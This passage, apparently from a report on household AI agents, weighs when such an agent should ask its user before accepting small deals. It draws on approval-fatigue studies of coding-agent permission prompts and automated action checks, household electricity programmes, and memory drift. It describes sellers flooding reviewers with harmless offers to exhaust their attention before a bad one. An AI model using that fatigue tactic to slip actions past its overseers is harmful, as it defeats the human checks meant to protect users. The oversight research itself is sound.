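Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to exploit, but only until sellers work it out from the agent's responses. Changing it on a known schedule is no better. Officials in Colombia tracked limits that changed every January. In the two weeks before a four-month pre-election ban on direct contracts, they signed about three times the usual number. A cap that resets on the first of the month could cause a similar rush.

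A random threshold is harder for a seller to learn. Suppose the agent draws a new limit between $3 and $7 for every offer, with all values equally likely, and the user rejects any unwanted charge the agent asks about. A charge of x dollars in that range goes through without the agent asking with probability (7 − x)/4, so the seller collects x(7 − x)/4 on average. The seller's best price is $3.50, which brings in about $3.06 per attempt, compared with $5 if the limit were fixed at $5 and the seller knew it.

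A fixed limit of $3 would protect the household about equally well, but the agent would have to ask about every honest $4 offer. With the random limit, it asks about only a quarter of them. But the seller can still send many small charges, so a random limit doesn't replace a cumulative cap.

This protection makes the agent less predictable. It might buy a $4 item without asking on Monday and ask about the same item on Thursday, and the user could reasonably think it was broken. A household can limit the confusion by applying the random limit only between $3 and $7 and never letting the agent accept anything above $7 without asking. The payment system can enforce the upper bound, and the user can know the rule without knowing each draw. For late charging with a familiar power company, a random limit is probably unnecessary even with these bounds, and a plain limit the user can remember is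 better.

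## What happens when users are asked too often

An agent that asks more often can get worse answers. Its questions protect the household only if the user reads them, and someone who has just approved forty harmless offers may not read the next one.

The best measurements of this come from programmers who use Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's agent for writing software and running commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before most commands and file changes. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). By August, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

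A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may read plans more closely, but a plan also contains more choices to disagree with. Testing whether users read the prompts requires including some they should reject.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

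Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a coding environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In "auto mode", where a second AI model checks actions instead of the user, the check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so human review added almost nothing to the automated check.

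The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have wanted only to finish and get paid. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. A check can also stop many dangerous commands simply by stopping too many commands. But 13.6% is so low that even if programmers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

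Gomes and McPeak, who announced a similar automated review at the coding company Cursor, also write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer an AI check as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users can't always control the check.

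On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people use those apps for things other than programming, but the published safety data covers only Claude Code. This matters for small deals because an automated check can recognise a command that wipes a database, which is dangerous for almost anyone, but it can't recognise that a $4 curry sauce is dangerous for one household without information about the allergy.

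### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from February, covers ordinary use of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

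Anthropic suggests that experienced users switch from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That makes sense, since a user who approves each step can refuse at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who disliked the agent had probably left long before their 750th session.

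Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can run the code and see if it works. A grocery customer may never find out that the agent passed over a better offer. Nobody watches a household agent decide at 2 a.m. when to charge the car, so the closest the user can come to interrupting it is to cancel a deal afterwards.

### The threshold when users miss bad offers

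The single-offer rule at first assumed that the user always answers correctly. Suppose instead that, when the agent asks, the user approves every good offer but catches only a share r of the bad ones. Accepting without asking gains pg − (1 − p)L on average, as before. Asking gains pg − (1 − r)(1 − p)L − c on average, because the bad offers that the user misses still cause losses. Subtracting the first gain from the second shows that asking is better only when r(1 − p)L exceeds c.

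With p at 90%, L at $20 and c at $1, the expected loss from accepting is $2, so asking pays only if the user catches more than half of the bad offers. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, a $1 question would pay only if the expected loss exceeded $7.35. At the 5% rate after 50 prompts, that loss would have to exceed $20.

The agent can also refuse. The table compares a parking swap that would gain the household $6 with a sauce swap that would gain it $1.50. Both have a 90% chance of suiting the household and a possible loss of $20.

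| What the agent does | Parking swap | Sauce swap |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a user who catches every bad offer | $4.40 | $0.35 |
| Asks a user who catches 65% | $3.70 | −$0.35 |
| Asks a user who catches 50% | $3.40 | −$0.65 |
| Asks a user who catches 13.6% | $2.67 | −$1.38 |
| Accepts silently | $3.40 | −$0.65 |
| Refuses silently | $0 | $0 |

For the parking swap, the agent should ask if the user catches more than half of the bad offers, and otherwise accept. For the sauce, it should ask only if the user catches more than 82.5% of the bad offers, and otherwise refuse, even though asking would often be better than buying without asking.

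### Why the coding figure does not fit shopping

It would be a mistake to put 13.6% into a shopping agent's formula, because a permission prompt in a coding agent usually shows a technical command whose effects are hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' access to files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. One example is a request to run a short setup script, which looks routine but can contain any code. A question about pasta is much easier to understand, and the user is the best judge of their own taste. Programmers may also face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while the household gets about three offers.

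Small stakes could push the rate the other way, because few people will read an ingredients list to avoid losing 40 cents.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied decisions closer to household deals. In this experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time. About 35% of these participants approved $12 travel insurance that nobody had requested, and 32% approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

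These two purchases suggest a catch rate of about two thirds, which would make it worth asking about the parking swap. But the same people blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. If the user wrongly rejected 6% of good parking swaps, the household would lose about 32 cents per question on average, making silent acceptance about 2 cents better than asking.

Yan's figures are rough guides, because the participants had no real money at stake and some may have wanted the insurance. The experiment also made it easy to stay alert, because more than a third of the actions were overreach. A good household agent might send dozens of harmless offers before a bad one.

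The participants spent about 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. At the values of time used earlier, that is 4 to 8 cents per question, far less than the dollar assumed for the household. With an expected loss of $2 and an 8-cent question, asking beats silent acceptance if the user catches more than 4% of bad offers. A hurried glance can therefore be worthwhile if it really is quick, and an agent deciding whether to ask shouldn't assume that the user will spend as long as a careful answer takes but catch only as many bad offers as a careless one would. But Yan's participants were already looking at the screen, and a question takes longer than eight seconds when it interrupts something else, such as dinner.

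A provider could measure r directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user catches them. A shopping agent could occasionally present an offer that breaks one of the household's own rules, record the answer and never complete the deal. Twenty such tests would estimate r with a standard error of about 11 percentage points if the true rate were 50%, but the user would have to answer all twenty extra questions. Sending one test to each of 1,000 willing households would reduce the error to under 2 points, but would give only an average across households.

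### How one question weakens the next

So far, r has been a fixed number, but it probably depends on how often the agent asks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. If that number is 25, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied this curve to 125 coding actions that an AI model had scored for risk. When the agent asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through because the simulated reviewer was tired. When it asked about only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% got through. The best escalation rate was well below 100%, but Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. The curve also looks optimistic compared with Anthropic's study, in which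 testers caught only about 17% early in the session, less than Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted. However, the simulation doesn't include rest, and a household user can start fresh each morning.

An extra question can therefore take up the user's attention and also make them less careful with the other questions. Suppose the agent asks 20 questions a month, each about an offer with an expected loss of $2, and one more question would make the user 1 percentage point less likely to catch each bad offer. The extra question would add 20 × $2 × 0.01, or 40 cents, in expected losses. The agent should then treat a question that takes $1 worth of attention as if it took $1.40 worth.

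A dishonest seller could exploit this fatigue by sending dozens of harmless offers before a bad one. Turan notes that attackers already use floods of alerts to exhaust security analysts. In the simulation, when the agent asked about 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the agent asked about 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. A household agent could also limit how many questions any one seller can trigger.

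### Plans, digests, delays and budgets

Users could write rules in advance instead of answering each question, but many put off the decision. Another group in Yan's experiment set "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and a standing mandate made up mostly of "ask" doesn't save much attention. They then approved 61% of the requests to add travel insurance, compared with 35% in the group that had to approve everything. Yan can't explain the difference, and recruited some people later for this group only, so it may not come from the rules.

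An agent can reduce the number of single questions in other ways. They differ most in what happens if the user does nothing:

| Method | When the user can object | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before a group of deals | The agent makes none of them |
| Digest | After a group of deals | The deals stand |
| Cancellation window | Before one deal becomes final | The deal goes through |
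| Question budget | Before the few deals the agent asks about | The agent makes none of those |

With **approval of a plan**, the user could approve a whole week of deals at once, such as charging the car late on four nights, swapping up to five brands, and lending out the parking space on Tuesday afternoon. The user can see how the deals fit together, including whether the car will be ready for a trip. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people do push back on plans. But a fault that the user misses can affect the whole week, and the way the agent presents the plan may influence the user's decision.

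In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how an AI coding agent's recommendations influenced 50 professional analysts. At each of four points in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. But a user who approves a plan with a recommendation attached may add little judgment of their own.

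The agent could describe the consequences of each option without recommending one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that each approval request restate what the user wanted, refer to one exact action, and show the combined effect of that action and earlier ones. For example, "This leaves the car at 40% on Saturday morning" is more useful than "Accept 80 cents to delay charging?"

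Grouping questions into a digest saves attention because the user switches tasks only once. If opening the digest takes 60 cents' worth of attention and each item takes another 20 cents' worth, ten questions use $2.60 worth of attention, compared with $10 if asked separately. At 26 cents per question and an expected loss of $2, the user needs to catch only 13% of bad offers for asking to be worthwhile. However, a long list can lead to the same hurried approval as a stream of prompts, and an offer for tonight's charging can't wait for a Sunday digest.

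A digest can instead list deals the agent has already made. The user then learns of a bad pasta swap only after it happens, but can prevent later ones. If the agent makes three bad swaps a week and each loses 40 cents, a user who reads the digest every week and objects will lose $1.20. Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants saw single prompts, so neither study gives a catch rate for digests.

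**A cancellation window** makes acceptance the default. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. Suppose the agent accepts the parking swap, sends a notice that takes 5 cents' worth of attention, and gives the user a day to cancel. If the user catches 30% of bad swaps in time and cancelling takes a dollar's worth of effort, the window saves 10% × 30% × $19, or 57 cents, which leaves it 52 cents better than silent acceptance after subtracting the notice. A $1 question that catches 65% of bad swaps is only 30 cents better. The window does better despite catching fewer than half as many bad swaps, because a user who is happy with the deal hardly has to do anything.

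The 30% figure is a guess. The best evidence on how often people override a default comes from household electricity programmes. A user who doesn't respond during a window may be asleep. A window is also unsuitable for sharing data and for anything the agent has no authority to accept.

**A fixed limit on questions** makes the agent choose which ones to ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight language models in customer service and shopping tasks, where simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task.

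| Limit per task | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 80% |

With question budgets, the agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but this makes the budgets look better than they are, because agents that asked nothing already scored fairly well. The simulated users also never get tired, so the experiment measures the loss from asking fewer questions but not any gain from users giving better answers. If a real user who got fewer questions were a quarter more likely to catch a bad offer, that could make up for losing a fifth of the gain from asking.

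Zhang and colleagues found that telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%, so the software has to enforce the limit. They also had two people compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Whether the questions had been worth asking predicted which conversation the two readers found more tiring much better than question length, which was a poor predictor. When an agent checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the demand on attention fell by another 13%, mostly because the agent dropped low-value questions.

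Limiting a household's agent to eight questions a month has much the same effect as assigning a higher dollar cost to each question. If 20 offers would justify asking at a cost of $1, the agent can raise the assumed cost until only about eight do. It should keep one or two questions in reserve, since the most important offer may arrive late in the month. Once it has used all eight, it should accept or refuse offers without asking, and refuse any that it isn't authorized to accept alone.

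### What prompts teach the user

Users who are asked less often also have fewer chances to learn what the agent does. A user who has approved each late charge for two weeks has seen how the agent trades money against battery level, and may notice sooner when it gets this wrong. A user who has never been asked may not know what to look for in a digest.

The February figures from Anthropic fit this argument, since users start by approving individual actions and later interrupt more often. But the figures don't show that users learned anything from the prompts, because those users also saw the agent's results, and manual approval was the default when they began. Users could also learn over weeks and still tire within an afternoon, so the decline among the testers doesn't settle the question either. A provider could test it by asking half of its new users questions and sending the other half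 notices of completed deals, then planting the same bad offer in both groups a month later.

Until someone runs such a trial, the agent could ask more often in the first few weeks, when the answers help it most, and less often after that. Notices and digests can then show the user what the agent is doing without requiring approval for every small deal.

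## What household electricity programmes show about opting in, automation and override

Electric utilities already make small recurring offers to households. Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment, so power can become very expensive for a few hours. In one week of June 2011, wholesale electricity in California mostly sold for less than $60 per megawatt-hour but at times rose above $1,000, as Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020), in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, show. Utilities therefore pay households to use less at peak times, or charge them more if they don't. This is called demand response. A single event is often worth only a dollar or two to the household, much like a payment for charging the car late. (Groceries are a looser match, because people's tastes in food vary more than their reasons for delaying a water heater.)

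A utility running such a programme has to decide how households join, who turns the heating down at each event, and how a household can refuse. The same decisions come up for an AI agent with a standing mandate.

### Joining by choice or by default

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, which serves about 530,000 households, tested two ways of enrolling customers in new price plans. It randomly chose some households to invite and others to enroll by default, with a letter explaining that they could leave. A control group heard nothing. The standard price was 9 to 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. One plan charged 75 cents between 4 and 7 p.m. on 12 days each summer and slightly less than the standard price at other times. The utility announced those days at least a day ahead. The other plan charged 27 cents during the same hours on every working day.

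About 20% of the invited households joined, after the utility mailed them two packets, hung notices on their doors and ran a two-month phone campaign. The default groups got one packet and a reminder postcard. Fewer than 5% of the default households left before the new prices began in June 2012, and about 90% of those that hadn't moved were still enrolled at the end of the second summer.

More than 70% of households would therefore have stayed on whichever plan they were given, old or new. Fowlie and colleagues call these households passive and estimated their response to the new prices by comparing the invited groups with the default groups. Random assignment gave both the same mix of people, but passive households faced the new prices only in the default groups, so they should account for the difference in electricity use.

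During the 75-cent hours, households that had chosen to join cut their use by 0.66 kilowatt-hours per hour, or roughly a quarter, while passive households cut theirs by 0.24, or about a tenth. Between 4 and 7 p.m. on ordinary weekdays, passive households on this plan saved about half as much as the joiners.

Default enrolment still saved more in total, because it reached many more people. It cut use during the 75-cent hours by 0.305 kilowatt-hours per hour, averaged over every household the utility approached, compared with 0.129 for the invitation. In the second summer, the joiners responded less while the passive households responded more, perhaps because they had gained experience with the plan.

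### Why the savings hardly affected who joined

About half of all households would have paid less on the 75-cent plan without changing their electricity use, for instance because they used little power on hot afternoons. Fowlie and colleagues calculated what each household stood to gain or lose from its meter readings the previous summer. Enrolment was almost unrelated to these potential savings, although the households with the most to gain would have been the most likely to join if people had compared the plans. Of the households that chose to leave after being enrolled by default, 48% on the 75-cent plan and 60% on the 27-cent plan would have saved money by staying.

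The effort of switching, which economists often use to explain why people stick with defaults, only partly explains these households' choices. If switching takes effort worth s dollars, an invited household joins only if it would gain more than s, and a household enrolled by default leaves only if it would lose more than s. This model explains why most households stayed put, but it wrongly predicts that those that switched had the most at stake. When Fowlie and colleagues fitted it to the data, the estimated effort was implausibly large for something that took a phone call, a text or an email.

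Procrastination is also a poor explanation. Invited households had to join by June 1, and the deadline should have prompted those with the most to gain to act, but there was almost no sign that it did.

Inattention fits better. In this account, households guess what the plan is worth instead of working it out. If switching takes $10 worth of effort, and the guesses follow a bell curve with an average gain of $3.53 and a standard deviation of $7.73, about 20% of households expect to gain more than $10 and join if invited. About 4% expect to lose more than $10 and leave if enrolled by default. The other 76% accept whatever they are given. Fowlie and colleagues chose the average and standard deviation to match the observed shares, so the match is weak evidence for inattention. The better evidence is that households' choices had so little to do with the savings.

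Ignoring the letter was probably sensible. An informed choice would have gained the average household an estimated $3 to $14 over two years. Someone on average pay earns that in five to 22 minutes, and working out an electricity bill at several prices can easily take longer. Including the savings from changed habits raises the gain to between $24 and $31, but that leaves out the discomfort of a warmer house.

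Households may also have taken the default as advice from a utility they trusted. Fowlie and colleagues can't rule this out, and note that Sacramento's utility is unusually well regarded. Users may trust an AI agent's default settings in the same way, even if the agent's provider earns a commission on the deals.

### Who acts at each event

In Sacramento, households had to turn down their own air conditioners whichever way they had joined. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the utility does this instead. About 1,000 Canadian households took part for 17 months, some only for comparison. About three times a month, each household in a programme got notice of a three-hour event the next morning or evening. It earned 1 Canadian dollar for cutting its electricity use by 10% during the event, 2 for 30% and 3 for 50%. Each household had its own random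 schedule of events, so the researchers could compare it with households that had no event at that hour.

Researchers randomly invited households to one of three programmes. In the manual programme, people had to turn devices down by hand. In the app programme, electricians fitted controllers to baseboard heaters, water heaters or car chargers, and people could switch these devices off from their phones. The automatic programme used the same equipment, but the utility turned the devices down unless the household overrode it.

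| | Automatic | App | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited households that took part | 42% | 48% | 59% |
| Average cut during events | 26.3% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Average cut on days when nobody opened the app | 22% | 2% | 2% |
| Average cut per invited household | 13.7% | 3.7% | 2.8% |

The controllers made almost no difference when people had to operate them. Some households in the app and manual programmes saved as much as those in the automatic programme, but with more effort. The best performers in those programmes opened the utility's app on 54% to 60% of days, compared with 32% for the best performers in the automatic programme.

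The rewards help explain this. A household that cut its use by 26% earned 1 Canadian dollar, or about 75 US cents, which is less than the value of the attention one question takes in the household example. The automatic programme didn't need that attention, so the same reward was worthwhile.

Bailey and colleagues also tested higher rewards. At some evening events, the payments were 1, 3 and 6 Canadian dollars instead of 1, 2 and 3, but households responded no more strongly. The researchers take this as a sign that effort matters more than money. However, the test was weak, because a household had to cut its use by at least 30% to earn anything extra and by 50% to earn double, while the average cut in the app and manual programmes was about 5%.

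In Sacramento, however, the households that joined cut their use by about a quarter without a utility controlling their devices. But they faced only 12 expensive days each summer, and they paid the higher price whether or not they responded. People may well be willing to act by hand a dozen times a year when ignoring the event costs them money, but a household agent that gets 100 offers a month can't rely on them to handle each one by hand.

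The Canadian households were also unusually keen. The utility emailed about 306,000 customers and advertised elsewhere, and about 9,000 households joined its app. The researchers invited only people from this group. Fowlie and colleagues describe a Los Alamos trial in which 64% of people who had already volunteered for a study chose a new electricity price, although such offers usually attract between 2% and 10%. The 42% uptake of the automatic programme is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary customers would join. Bailey and colleagues also don't report how many households dropped out over the 17 months.

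### How often people override

Households in the automatic programme could cancel a whole event in advance or release a single device during the event. They did so only 4% of the time, counting each device at each event separately. About 90% of these overrides involved thermostats.

Override rates are higher in studies that look only at thermostats. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) covers 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019, when users overrode 12.9% of events. NRECA's *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021) reports that people in a pilot by American electric cooperatives opted out of 13% of summer events and 6% of winter ones. In *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, the rate was 35%. The events differed in length and temperature, and the studies may count overrides differently, so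 averaging these figures would make little sense.

People also differ in how readily they override. In the 2019 data, overrides depended on the outdoor temperature, the length of the event, how often a person normally changed the thermostat and whether they had been through such events before. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), which covers about 5,000 American households, similarly found that past overrides helped to predict how people responded to later events. An agent should therefore learn from overrides. For example, a user who cancels late charging on two Thursdays may need to be somewhere on Friday mornings.

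Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) show how much people will override automation when it is easy. For *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, they recruited 1,385 volunteer households in California and gave a random group of them free smart thermostats. Engineers' models predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas, but the researchers found no significant saving on either over 18 months. Most users scheduled temperatures close to the government's energy-saving advice. They then changed the temperature by hand about 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer.

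These people were overriding their own schedules, not a utility's. An energy planner would say they undid the savings, but for the users the schedule was a guess about what would be comfortable, and they corrected it when it was wrong. A household agent works for the user, so it should accept the correction and not try to make overriding harder.

The result has also added to distrust of the technology. The Independence Institute's *Smart Thermostats Are Looking Like Dumb Policy*, an opinion piece, uses it to attack smart thermostats and raises concerns about what utilities might do with them. Giving people finer control may help with such concerns. *Effects of Granular Control on Customers' Perspective and Behavior* describes a field study in large commercial buildings in New York, whose operators could opt out of individual measures during an event. Having this option removed their feeling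 of being forced and made them more willing to adopt automatic control. Households may react differently, since building operators are professionals with tenants to keep happy. Still, the finding is a further reason to let users stop one class of deals without cancelling the rest.

### Handing over the car

Car charging is the closest match to a deal in the example household, and recent trials of it have had different results. In *AI in Charge*, Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues (2026) studied a tariff under which software decides when to charge the car, based on wholesale prices. They offered randomly chosen households money to join. They found that, over more than a year, the tariff cut household demand at peak hours by 42%. Evison (2025) reports in *AI-managed EV charging 'could save £650' on bills* that the shift could save drivers up to £650 on their bills.

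Drivers mostly left the software alone. It managed 97.7% of the electricity, and more than half of the households never overrode it, according to GB News. But a large minority, perhaps nearly half, overrode it at least once. They may have needed to do so only once, such as on the evening before a long drive, but a provider that looked only at the 97.7% might wrongly conclude that hardly anyone needed the override button.

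Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, tried something similar on people who hadn't volunteered. Their experiment covered all of the more than 12,000 eligible households with electric cars at a utility in San Mateo, California. The utility asked some of them to let it control their charging, but few agreed, even for high payments. The average effect on electricity use among everyone who got the offer was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out even a modest one.

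The two results are compatible. If a programme cuts its members' peak use by 40% but only one household in 20 joins, the average cut across all households is 2%. Metcalfe and colleagues also found that their randomised estimates differed meaningfully from non-randomised ones, because the two methods covered different households. Their 42% may therefore not apply to drivers who would decline the tariff.

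Another reason not to let a simple price rule choose the hour is that many households may end up with the same one. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* that cheap night rates led many cars to start charging at once, which created new and larger peaks. Managing the charging centrally avoided this. Thousands of household agents that all accept the same 2 a.m. offer could cause the same problem, so a power company would do better to offer them different hours.

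### Why a low override rate doesn't prove consent

A household that overrides 4% of events may not have wanted all of the other 96%, because it can fail to notice or override an unwanted event. Suppose it would have refused a share u of events if asked, and that it notices and overrides an unwanted event with probability v. If it never overrides an event it wants, the override rate is u × v. A rate of 4% could then mean that 4% of events were unwanted and the household overrode all of them, that 8% were unwanted and it overrode half, or that 40% were unwanted and it overrode one in ten.

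The Canadian data don't show which of these is closest. Most overrides involved thermostats, perhaps because people mind a cold room more than a cold water tank. But people can also feel a cold room at once, whereas they may not notice that the water heater was off unless they run out of hot water.

*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that infrequent overrides can reflect consent. The study used data from more than 2,100 people in the Toronto area, according to Georgia Tech (2024). The researchers randomly encouraged people to turn on a thermostat feature that cut back the air conditioning when electricity was most expensive. Homes became warmer than their owners preferred, mainly where someone was in during the day, yet people seldom overrode the feature. Blonz and colleagues conclude that people were willing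 to accept slight discomfort to save money.

That seems a fair reading, because these people had chosen to turn on the feature and could feel what it did. The frequent overrides in California also suggest that people change the thermostat when they are uncomfortable enough, though someone who is only slightly too warm may not bother. This reasoning doesn't apply to an unnoticed grocery swap that saves 40 cents.

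Suppose an agent starts with a 20% chance that the user objects to its heating deals, and the same chance for its pasta deals. If a user who objects would override any given heating deal with a probability of 25%, then by Bayes' rule, ten heating deals without an override lower the chance of an objection to about 1.4%. If the probability of an override is only 1% for pasta, ten pasta deals without one lower the chance only to about 18%, so the agent learns almost nothing from the user's silence.

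Staying enrolled is similarly ambiguous. In Sacramento, the utility sent customers a reminder before the second summer, which led to a significant rise in departures among those enrolled by default. Some had apparently stayed only because they hadn't thought about leaving. In a survey after the trial, though, almost 90% of customers on the new plans were satisfied, compared with 80% on the standard price, and fewer than 7% disagreed that they wanted to stay. But only 26% of the default customers answered, and people who pay no attention to their electricity plan are probably less likely to fill in a survey about it.

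According to NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, 80% of drivers who answered a 2025 survey about a trial called CrowdFlex gave favourable feedback on being paid to keep their cars plugged in and available. The response rate was 36%, and all the respondents were already taking part in the trial.

### Default enrolment or opting in with automatic action

Default enrolment is hard to beat if the aim is to make as many deals as possible. In Sacramento, it cut use during the 75-cent hours by about 12% across all households enrolled by default, even without automation. In the Canadian trial, automatic action cut participants' use by 26%. An opt-in programme with automatic action would therefore need just under half of all households to join to save as large a share. The comparison is rough, because one trial took place in Californian summers and the other in Canadian winters, but the enrolment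 needed is far above the 20% that Sacramento achieved with a long campaign.

Neither experiment combined default enrolment with automatic action. That combination would probably produce the most deals, including the most unwanted ones, because a passive household could no longer avoid them by doing nothing when an event came.

The number of deals is the wrong way to judge a household agent. Suppose a provider wants to switch on late charging for 100 users. If it does so by default, 5 users leave, 75 gain $4 a month, and 20 lose money without noticing. If it invites them instead, 20 join, and 19 of those gain $4 a month while one loses money. These numbers are invented, but the shares of users who leave and join are close to Sacramento's.

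| Monthly loss for a user whom it doesn't suit | Total gain with default enrolment | Total gain with an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $180 | $70 |
| $15 | $0 | $61 |

The two totals are equal at a loss of about $11.80. Default enrolment is therefore better in total for deals that do little harm when they go wrong, and worse for deals like data sharing, where the harm can be large. The total also doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. With a $6 loss, 20 users each lose $72 a year on an arrangement they never chose, so that others can gain. It is also doubtful that the agent has authority to make those deals, since these users have only failed to answer a letter.

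The low enrolment in San Mateo makes this worse. If people ignored the offer because they were busy, default enrolment would give many of them something they would have liked. If they turned it down because they don't want anyone else to control their car, default enrolment would override a real preference. The Sacramento evidence favours the first explanation, but it comes from a price plan, which left people in charge of their own appliances.

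A household agent can mostly avoid the dilemma. The utilities had to reach people by post, among bills and advertising, but an agent can ask about each common class of deals during setup, with neither answer preselected, and then act automatically on the classes the user approves. This keeps most of the benefit that the Canadian households got from automation, because responding to every event was the effort that put people off.

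Each agreement should include a limit on the agent, such as never leaving the battery below 60% in the morning. A user who skips the question hasn't agreed, so the agent should let the car charge as usual. It can mention late charging again when the user next opens the app to check the electricity bill.

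## When the user's wishes change after the mandate is given

A standing mandate reflects what the user wanted on the day they set it up. Suppose the household approves late charging in March. In October one partner starts a job with an early shift, and within two weeks the user overrides four late charges. This looks like principal drift, a change in the user's wishes or circumstances after the mandate began. But overrides can have other causes too:

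| What changed | Example | Likely clue | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes | The household is tired of own-brand pasta | Complaints build up slowly about one kind of deal | Ask about that kind of deal |
| The user's circumstances | A new baby, a lost job | Several kinds of deal go wrong at about the same time | Ask about every kind the event affects |
| The offers | "Late charging" now also lets the power company draw power from the car | Trouble starts with one company's new terms | Treat the offer as new and ask again |
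| The agent | An update makes it quicker to accept | Trouble starts on the same day for many users | The provider fixes the agent |

If a user overrides an agent's deals because of a faulty update, and the agent takes this as a change of taste, it will learn a preference the user never had. Only the provider can see whether many users began overriding their agents on the same day, so the provider should check this before the agent asks any user whether their wishes have changed.

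The agent should also treat a change in circumstances differently from a change in taste, because circumstances often change back. A user who loses their job may want cheaper brands of everything for six months and then the old ones again. In such cases, the agent should suspend the old permissions instead of deleting them.

Past purchases can also mislead. *HabitusMem* (2026) notes that a gift for a friend reveals little about the buyer's own taste. In another of its examples, a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Agents that worked from fragments of the user's history ordered the wrong wine or none at all.

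Some of the best data on how often everyday wishes change come from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants described a new experience they had planned, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences before and after. Of the 470 experiences that took place or were under way, 17.5% came with a large change, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That figure includes any changes that would have happened without the experience. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and most worked in data annotation or AI training.

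An agent's behavior can change as it builds up memories, even if its provider changes nothing. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 105 invented work tasks, adding irrelevant memories about the user's private life, such as a hatred of waiting. The models changed 38% to 83% of the important settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had tuned the scenarios to produce this effect, so the rates are a worst case, and the models are no longer the newest. But the memory software they tested often saved a preference as a general rule without its context, which could easily happen in a household. For example, an agent for a user who always books the cheapest flight might also buy the cheapest curry sauce, regardless of its ingredients.

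Repeated summarising can also exaggerate a preference, according to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026). "Prefers mild curry" might become "avoids spicy food" after a few rounds, and then "never buy anything spicy".

### When the authority lapses

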